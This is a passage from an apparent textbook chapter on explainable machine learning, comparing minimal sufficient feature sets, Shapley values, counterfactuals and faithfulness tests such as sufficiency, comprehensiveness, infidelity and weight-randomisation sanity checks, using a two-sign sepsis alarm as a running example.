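Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for the smallest part of an input that produces the same decision by itself. Write x_S for the case with every feature outside the set S masked, and τ for the threshold. S is a minimal sufficient set if

f(x_S) ≥ τ, and f(x_T) < τ for every smaller set T inside S.

Checking every set is impossible for large inputs, so Carter and colleagues use backward selection. At each step, the program tests each remaining feature and masks the one whose removal lowers the output least. It continues until every feature is masked, even if the output falls below the threshold τ, because the output may rise again. It then restores features in reverse order and stops as soon as the output reaches τ. The restored features form the first set. The program masks that set permanently and repeats the search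 on the rest, until the remaining features can no longer produce the decision.

For 40 clinical measurements, finding the first set takes 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 runs of the model, a tiny fraction of the number needed to check every subset. The search guarantees only that removing any single feature from the set would drop the output below τ. There may still be a smaller set that keeps the output at or above τ.

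In the alarm example, both signs are present, and masking a sign sets it to 0. Masking either sign alone leaves the output at 1, so the program breaks the tie arbitrarily and masks lactate (A) first. Masking blood pressure (B) as well changes the output to 0. Restoring blood pressure returns the output to 1, so the first set is {B}. With only blood pressure masked, lactate still gives an output of 1, so the second set is {A}. With both masked, the output is 0 and the search ends.

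Carter and colleagues usually mask a feature by replacing it with its average value, and this choice can affect the result as much as the choice of baseline affects attributions. If half of all patients have each sign, the average patient is (0.5, 0.5), for whom f is already 1, so the method returns no set. They defend this behaviour by arguing that a decision the model makes even for the average input is a default, and that it is hard to say which of the patient's values was responsible. If only a tenth of patients have each sign, the average patient's output is 0.2 and the method finds {A} and {B} again.

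Real inputs can also contain several separate sets of features that are each enough to produce the output. In one beer review that a network had scored as positive about aroma, the method found three non-overlapping groups of words, any one of which was enough for a positive score.

### Proving that a set is enough

Backward selection tests one replacement value for each missing feature. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a stricter definition that covers all of them. A set S is sufficient if

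for every input x′, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x),

where f here stands for the final decision. It is minimal if no feature can leave it without breaking this guarantee. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) traces the idea through the literature, where such sets also go by the names "prime implicants", "abductive explanations" and "sufficient reasons". For the alarm, {A} passes because high lactate sets it off whatever the blood pressure, and {B} passes for the same reason.

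For a model with a handful of yes/no inputs, a program can check the definition against a table of all possible cases. A neural network needs a verifier, a program that either proves a property of the network for a whole region of inputs or finds an exception. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if the verifier proves that the set is still sufficient without it. Each check is hard because every ReLU unit that could be on for some inputs in the region and off for others may split the proof into two cases.

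These proofs cover only inputs within a fixed distance of the original, to keep the problem manageable. A proof that lactate was sufficient might hold for any blood pressure within a few units of the recorded one but not cover a normal pressure, which is the comparison a clinician would probably have in mind.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, present their method as the first to scale to large neural networks while also shrinking the explanations. It calculates guaranteed bounds on the output and uses them to discard many irrelevant features at once, so it does not need to choose which feature to try first. On medium-sized and large networks, it was faster than an earlier method, VERIX+, and gave smaller sets of features. Because the bounds are cautious, a set may contain features that an exact proof would remove, so the researchers also estimate how far each set is from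 a truly minimal one. Exact, unrestricted proofs are still not routine for large networks.

### When either sign would have been enough

A clinician who asks about the high lactate in the patient with both signs should be told that it was sufficient to set off the alarm but not necessary, because the other sign would have set it off alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would have produced the effect without the other.

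The two answers differ because they address different questions. The alarm's formula is fully known, so the difference doesn't come from not knowing how the model works. The answers reverse for the same patient if a second alarm sounds only when both signs are present.

| For a patient with both signs | Alarm that needs either sign | Alarm that needs both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that silence it | remove A and B together | remove A, or remove B |
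| Minimal sufficient sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Shapley values, baseline of neither sign | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When a patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure, the Shapley values are the same for an alarm that needs only one of these signs and an alarm that needs both. A panel showing "high lactate, low blood pressure" is also the same for both alarms. A nurse who has just learned that the lactate result came from a mislabelled sample would need to know which rule applied, because the warning still stands only if low blood pressure alone was enough to trigger it.

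The first two rows of the table mirror each other for a general reason that Marques-Silva and Huang explain. To change an output, one has to change at least one feature in every set that is sufficient to produce it. Each minimal set of features to change therefore contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set, and vice versa. The complete list of either kind is enough to work out the other, but a panel has room for only one or two entries, which are not enough to work out the rest.

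A record of what was enough to produce an output is easily confused with a record of what would have changed it. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, had a rule that treated a negative Gram stain and a round shape as strong evidence that a bacterium was *Neisseria*. Wachter and colleagues paraphrase this rule as a counterfactual, saying that without those two features the program would not have been confident. They concede in a footnote that the rule and the counterfactual are not equivalent, because the program might still have identified some samples without those features as *Neisseria*.

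### An irrelevant feature with the top score

Sufficient sets can also be used to check attributions. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature *relevant* to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argued that Shapley values can conflict with this division even when they are computed exactly.

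One of Marques-Silva and Huang's examples has four yes/no features. The output is 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. In the case to be explained, all four features are 0 and so is the output. Features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee that output, because it can't be 1 unless one of them is 1. They are the only minimal set that does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, which is larger in absolute terms than the −0.120 each of the other three gets.

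The calculation treats every input as equally likely, so the average output is 3/16. Learning that feature 1 is 0 rules out half the inputs, all of which give an output of 0, so the average doubles to 3/8. The calculation credits feature 1 with that rise, even though the actual output is 0 and would be 0 whatever value feature 1 had.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.7 per cent of the functions and ranked first in 1.9 per cent. Across the inputs of all the functions, their totals give rates of 10 per cent and about 0.16 per cent, respectively. These rates are not estimates for clinical models, which are not random draws from small logical functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings also occur in functions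 with arbitrarily many yes/no features.

Shapley values break none of their own axioms here. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the relevant axiom guarantees a score of zero only to a feature that never changes the prediction for any input. Feature 1 does change the prediction for some inputs. When feature 2 is the only other feature present, changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue more generally that "irrelevant" has several legitimate meanings and that methods aimed at different ones should not serve as benchmarks for each other. On this view, a conflict between a Shapley value and a sufficient set is no cause for alarm, because the first describes how the case moved away from the average and the second describes what guaranteed the result.

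The critics' use of "misleading" partly supports this reply. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a score as misleading if it breaks the rule that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Someone who doesn't accept that rule can accept the mathematics without agreeing that the scores are misleading. But the rule is close to what a reader of a panel would assume. Someone who sees a feature at the top of a list headed "reasons for this result" is unlikely to think that it pushed the average the other way and made no difference to the result.

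*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges two other objections, that the early examples could have been rare cases and that they treat class labels as numbers. The count of all four-feature functions partly answers the first.

The critics have since narrowed their objection to the characteristic function, the v(S) in the Shapley formula, which assigns a value to each set of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the flaws to this function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes them solely to the choice of it. The usual v(S) is an average output. The replacement gives a set the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the four-feature example, feature 1 then scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that the new functions are at least as hard to compute as the old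 ones. They also leave some ambiguity, since the two alarms in the table above still get 0.5 each.

The baseline is part of v(S). It changed the two-sign alarm's scores earlier, and it can also determine whether an irrelevant sign gets a nonzero score. Consider a patient with high lactate and normal blood pressure. The only minimal sufficient set is {A}, so blood pressure is irrelevant. If absent features take values from an average population in which half the patients have each sign, blood pressure still scores −0.125. If they take the values of a patient with neither sign, it scores 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a Shapley value reported without its value function "an underdetermined quantity", which seems a fair summary of the method's status after the dispute.

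### Changing the record and changing the patient

A counterfactual explanation describes how the model responds to a recorded value. Wachter and colleagues make this point by comparing it to explaining a person's belief. Their example is someone who trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn. It may be true that the person would not trust the stranger if the birthday were different, even though birthdays have nothing to do with honesty.

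They also trained a network to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage. For one woman, the explanation was that a two-hour insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a risk score of 0.51. The search changed her insulin and held her glucose, age and weight constant, but insulin and glucose affect each other in the body, so a treatment that changed one would probably change the other. The network's use of insulin as a predictor also doesn't show that changing it would prevent diabetes.

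Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification by noting that it works well for checking records for errors. If a clerk typed an income wrongly, correcting the entry changes only that number, and the counterfactual correctly predicts what the model will do. They accept that doctors choosing a treatment may eventually need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model. But they also want explanations to help people get a better result in future, and for that purpose holding everything else constant is a strong assumption. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 also shortens their time with their current employer, which the model may count against them. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time they reapply.

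The applicant wants the loan, which the model controls. If the score passes the threshold, the applicant gets it, even if the extra income was a one-off bonus and they are no better able to repay. But a patient wants to recover, and stopping the alarm may not help with that. If low blood pressure is the only sign, a drug that raises the pressure will silence the two-sign alarm, as the counterfactual predicts, while the infection that caused the low pressure may still be getting worse.

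## Testing whether a record is true of the model

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search return an answer for any model and any patient. The answer usually looks plausible, but it may not be faithful, meaning true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

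### How a convincing record can be false

One way to get plausible explanations is to train a second program on explanations people have written. The program learns to write what a person would have said about a case, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons the model never used.

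Comparing a record with an expert's answer doesn't show whether the record is true of the model. Suppose a sepsis model relied on the hour when someone ordered a blood test. A faithful panel would show the hour, and doctors would give it a low score because the hour makes no medical sense. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human reference answers as well as human ratings.

They also reject judging explanations by whether people make better decisions with them than without them, though this test sounds more objective. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust an output with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve because the highlights warned them of errors, even though every explanation gave a false account of the model.

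Researchers therefore test faithfulness by running the model. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests but do not defend them. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them identically. Integrated gradients fail a test based on this assumption because they score the signs differently for the two-sign alarm and for A + B(1 − A)², although the two formulas give the same output for all four patients. Someone who thinks the two formulas represent different reasoning can reject the assumption and keep the method.

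Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are similar, so an explanation shouldn't change much when the input barely changes. The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. Tests that delete features rely on this, but it doesn't hold for the alarm, because the effect of high lactate depends on whether blood pressure is low.

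Researchers can usually find a case where a method breaks one of these assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such disproofs unproductive, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and so must be wrong in some cases. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or a particular group of inputs.

### Three measures applied to the alarm

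Two common measures apply to a record that names a set of features, R. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the output when only those features remain, and *comprehensiveness* is the fall when they are the ones deleted:

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x with R deleted).

A faithful record should score low on sufficiency, despite the name, and high on comprehensiveness. The second alarm sounds only when both signs are present. The results below are for the patient with both signs, where deleting a sign means setting it to 0.

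| Record | Either-sign alarm: sufficiency | Either-sign alarm: comprehensiveness | Both-signs alarm: sufficiency | Both-signs alarm: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the either-sign alarm, the record "A" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because high lactate alone keeps the output at 1, but gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because the output stays at 1 when lactate is removed. For the both-signs alarm, these results are reversed. The record "A and B" scores perfectly on both measures for both alarms, so a panel can pass both tests and still not show the reader which rule the alarm follows.

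A record that lists every input always gets a perfect score for sufficiency, so records can be compared fairly only if they are the same length. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced the two measures in a 2020 benchmark, also average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in a text.

*Infidelity* applies to a full set of scores, φ. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

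infidelity(φ) = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here I is a randomly drawn change to the input, φ · I is the sum of each feature's score times the amount by which that feature falls, and E is the average over the draws. A lower result is better, but the result depends on which changes the tester chooses. If each draw deletes one of the alarm's signs, the output doesn't change, so scores of 0 and 0 (from gradients or single-feature removal) get a perfect result of 0, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 (from SHAP or integrated gradients) get 0.25. If each draw deletes both signs, the output falls by 1, so the scores of 0.5 get a result of 0 and the scores of 0 get 1. If all three deletions are equally likely, the scores of 0 get 0.33 and the scores of 0.5 get 0.17. The best possible scores for that mixture are 1/3 each, which none of the methods produced.

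Some testers also use completeness, the property that scores add up to the change in output, to measure faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that any method that satisfies completeness by construction passes this test trivially. Scores of 100 for lactate and −99 for blood pressure would also pass if the output changed by 1.

### When the measures rank records differently

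*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Its example is a model with four yes/no inputs that outputs 20 when all four are 1. Deleting one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the paper uses the two highest-scoring inputs as the record.

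| Scores for the four inputs | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The scores in the top row exactly match the effects of the four single deletions, but keeping only the two highest-scoring inputs gives an output of only 1. The model is ordinary in that switching an input on never lowers its output. This constructed example proves that reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

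Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict by breaking each measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Some test whether the scores predict changes in the output, some whether disturbing the named features changes the output, and some whether the named features are enough to preserve it.

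They conclude that the measures are different ways of making one vague requirement precise, namely that a record be accurate. Only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of features isn't one. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the listed features, and sufficiency tests whether those features were enough to produce it. The measures can disagree even when each is exactly right, so they aren't noisy estimates of a single quantity.

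On this view, whoever chooses a measure has to justify it by how the explanation will be used. The nurse with the mislabelled lactate sample needs a test that deletes lactate. An engineer who wonders whether one bad lactate reading could trigger an alarm in an otherwise healthy patient needs a test that keeps lactate and deletes the rest. Shanklin and colleagues look for this justification in the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. In their example of the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, these considerations favour one kind of reference applicant but don't settle how to treat factors that act together.

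The argument persuasively explains why the measures differ, but a vendor could abuse it by running all eight measures and then choosing a purpose to fit the most flattering result. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen measure with its justification, which would help most if the vendor did so before the test. They also cite a harsher finding by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) that some measures are too unreliable for real use.

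### What deletion does to the input

Like the attribution methods that remove features, these measures run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of the deleted feature or just the strangeness of the input. A method and its test can also share an error. For example, scores that come from replacing features with zero will tend to do well in a test that does the same.

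The replacement value can reverse a result. When deleting a sign meant setting it to 0, the record "A and B" had a perfect comprehensiveness score of 1 for the either-sign alarm. If deleting a sign instead means setting it to its average across patients, and half of all patients have each sign, both signs become 0.5 and the output stays at 1. Comprehensiveness then falls to 0, although the record, the model and the patient are the same.

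*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds the same sensitivity in two popular tests for images. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the score falls, and the insertion test restores them and measures how quickly it recovers. The paper uses theory and examples to argue that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little without knowing what replaced the pixels.

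Some testers use gentler replacements, such as a blurred copy of the image. Another method, ROAR, deletes the features from the data and retrains the model, so the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But retraining produces a different model, and a record may be true of the original model even if the new one performs well without the features the record lists.

This difficulty also affects one of the most recent tests. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which articles of the human rights convention were at issue in 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained it with and without a penalty meant to weaken stereotyped associations, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The penalty didn't change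 classification performance or make the predictions fairer, but it made the sufficiency of the SHAP explanations worse for every seed and at all three record lengths. A control version of the penalty, with its word pairs shuffled, had the same effect, so the decline didn't come from weakening stereotypes.

A hospital that updates its model and checks only the accuracy could miss a change of this kind. Sufficiency alone cannot show whether SHAP has become worse at finding the words that the model used or the new model performs less well on text with most of the words removed.

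### Randomising the model's weights

A tester can also alter the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that explained why the trained network recognised one should change. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network could do no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

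Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed it to show the tiger cat's stripes, so the stripes in the picture are poor evidence that the network used them. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without any training.

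With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the map after many layers had lost their trained weights. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself shows up in the map. But the signs of the scores had become random. The correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison included the signs, and stayed high when it ignored them. An analyst who saw only the map could easily have taken it for a real explanation.

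*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the test by showing that its outcome depends on the images. The experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had to name and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. When a picture has a single object on a plain background, there may be little for any map to highlight except that object.

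Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction. Guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised the model, but it clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. They traced this partly to the way that testers compare maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

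(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is 0 and the index is close to 0, which counts as a good result. A method that produced pure noise would therefore do extremely well. Gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

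Their other objection concerns the order in which the layers are randomised. While the top layers are random and the lower ones intact, the network computes g(h(x)), where h is the intact part and g the random part. If h doesn't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed this in VGG-16, where lakes, skin and grass remained irrelevant after they had randomised everything above the twelfth layer. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer. In one of these, ResNet-34, the outputs after a layer was randomised were still clearly correlated with the originals, so the explanations should be similar too.

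Binder and colleagues object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change when the model's weights are randomized, though they don't dispute that a good explanation should depend on what the model has learned. The test is still useful for catching a method whose maps stay the same when all the weights are random, provided that the images contain something else the maps could highlight. Passing the test proves little about a method, because maps of random noise also pass.

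Developers of new methods still use the weight-shuffling test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations between −0.24 and 0.28 after shuffling weights from the top layer down, and interprets these low values as a sign that the explanations depend on the model. Shuffling the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92, which could mean either that the explanations don't reflect that layer or that the network barely needs it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image model designed for readability, and also found that the maps changed a great deal.

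### Models with known effects

For an ordinary network, nobody has the correct explanation to compare a record with. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, avoided this problem by building models as sums of separate terms. If a risk score is the sum of one term for lactate and another for age and heart rate together, anyone can calculate how much each term adds for a given patient. When a term involves several features, the test adds up the explanation's scores for those features and compares the total with the amount the term adds.

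Their later paper, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), reports that SHAP did best on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, but the errors of every method grew as the formulas had more features and more terms in which features acted together. The paper also tests small networks and statistical models with the same additive structure on four real data sets, covering house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits. It measures the error as a cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation's scores are in the correct proportions. The average error was between 0 and 0.049 for SHAP and between 0.062 and 0.949 for LIME. Explanations whose scores added up to nearly the right output did not always divide it correctly among the features.

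SHAP has a built-in advantage here. In a sum of separate terms, a feature's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average, and the researchers add the average back before comparing. SHAP's low errors therefore confirm that the software calculates Shapley values correctly, but not that a reader wants those values. The test also doesn't check how a method divides credit within a term. The alarm is a single term with two features, so scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would count as perfect, as would 1 and 0. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the explanation's parts match the model's, and on that measure the alarm would get 0.5 out of 1. They expect the methods to do worse on ordinary networks, which have more interactions than their test models.

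### Cues that nobody suspected

One practical use of a faithful record is to catch a model whose predictions are right for a bad reason. To test LIME for this purpose, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Participants first saw ten of its predictions without explanations, including a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. More than a third trusted the classifier, and slightly under half mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. Trust fell substantially after they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

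The study was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues say. The task was also fairly easy, because snow is visible and has an everyday name, and the two mistakes were strong hints. Nearly half of the participants had already thought of snow, so LIME mostly confirmed a suspicion.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when no one already suspects a particular cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a slight background blur as cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. To check whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class associated with the cue. They called a model spurious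 if more than 85 per cent moved and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

When the tag was in the image, the attribution maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could therefore reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

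Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps that spurious and normal models produced for X-rays without a tag, which an engineer unaware of the tag might be looking at. For three of the four methods, the maps differed, with a similarity between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their scale. But an engineer normally has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

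They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned about possible spurious cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image; TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names; or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median answers.

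| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the spurious model. The explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and indicates doubt rather than rejection. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. Someone has to name the concept in advance to use TCAV, so it suits a person who already has a suspicion to check.

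*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. LIME explanations also revealed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", so an explanation can expose a cue, at least when the cue is in the text and looks out of place there. A background blur or a subtle pattern in a patient's blood results would not stand out in the same way.

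Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a particular cue to compute attributions for images that contain it, and for the class that it would favour. Their check for spurious models is more direct, because it needs no explanation method. An engineer can paste the hospital tag onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many predictions change, but must first think of the tag as a possible cue.

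## Why one decision can have several conflicting records

For the patient with both signs, single-feature removal gives high lactate a score of 0 and SHAP gives it 0.5. Neither score is a mistake, but a nurse who saw both would want to know which to believe. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often people who use such methods at work run into these conflicts and what they do about them.

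Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them (24) thought that scores from different methods were not comparable, so differences in the scores themselves bothered almost nobody. The data scientists cared whether two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order, and agreed on whether each one pushed the output up or down. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

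### Six ways to measure agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same sepsis alarm and rank four features by the size of their scores.

| Rank | One method | Another method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lactate, +0.5 | blood pressure, +0.4 |
| 2 | blood pressure, +0.3 | lactate, +0.3 |
| 3 | heart rate, −0.2 | heart rate, +0.2 |
| 4 | temperature, +0.1 | temperature, +0.1 |

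In the next table, the first four measures compare the top three features and the other two compare all four.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
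| Signed rank agreement | share with the same rank and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.83 |

These two lists agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another, so a claim that two methods disagree means little without the name of the measure.

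### How large the gaps were

The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used data on 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS data set, with 7 features), 1,000 German loan applicants (20 features), news sentences and photographs. The models included logistic regression, tree-based models and several kinds of neural network.

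For the network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. Plain gradients always agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input always agreed well with integrated gradients, but plain gradients and integrated gradients disagreed strongly. This disagreement is expected from their formulas, since integrated gradients multiply by the distance from a baseline and plain gradients don't.

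Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures on COMPAS, but that is weak evidence of real agreement because the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the measure can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71.

For the news sentences, the comparison used the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which Krishna and colleagues interpret as disagreement over more than 90 per cent of the top words. That interpretation is harsh, because adding a single word at the top of one of two identical lists moves every other word down a place and reduces rank agreement to 0.

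The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on the photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same predefined patches of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and Kernel SHAP also fit the same kind of formula to the same kind of altered image, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent confirmations.

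Explanation methods generally disagreed more on the loan data than on COMPAS, and at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods can disagree more when the data has more features or the model is more complex.

### How people chose between them

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or say that it depended. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was one of the options, and gradients multiplied by the input only 7 per cent of the time.

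Participants' reasons for choosing one explanation over another had little to do with whether the explanation was true of the model. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 per cent they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible record, which may not be the faithful one.

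Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements in it. Seven of the 14 had a personal rule for choosing a method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent (12 of the 14) used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. Fourteen people are too few to support a precise percentage, though the result fits what the interviews found.

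### The same method on equally good models

More recent studies have mostly extended this finding by keeping the explanation method fixed and changing the model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4 per cent of these comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, agreed much more closely than a tree-based model and a linear one did. Thackshanaramana also argues that more training data won't close this gap if features interact.

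These conflicts can arise even when SHAP is correct, because two models can give the same yes/no predictions for different reasons. For example, one simple alarm calculates 0.9A + 0.6B and another calculates 0.6A + 0.9B, where A is high lactate and B is low blood pressure. Each sounds when its total exceeds 0.5, so both sound for exactly the same patients as the two-sign alarm. For a patient with both signs, and a baseline of neither, SHAP correctly ranks lactate first for one alarm and blood pressure first for the other, so the patient's panel depends on which alarm the hospital bought.

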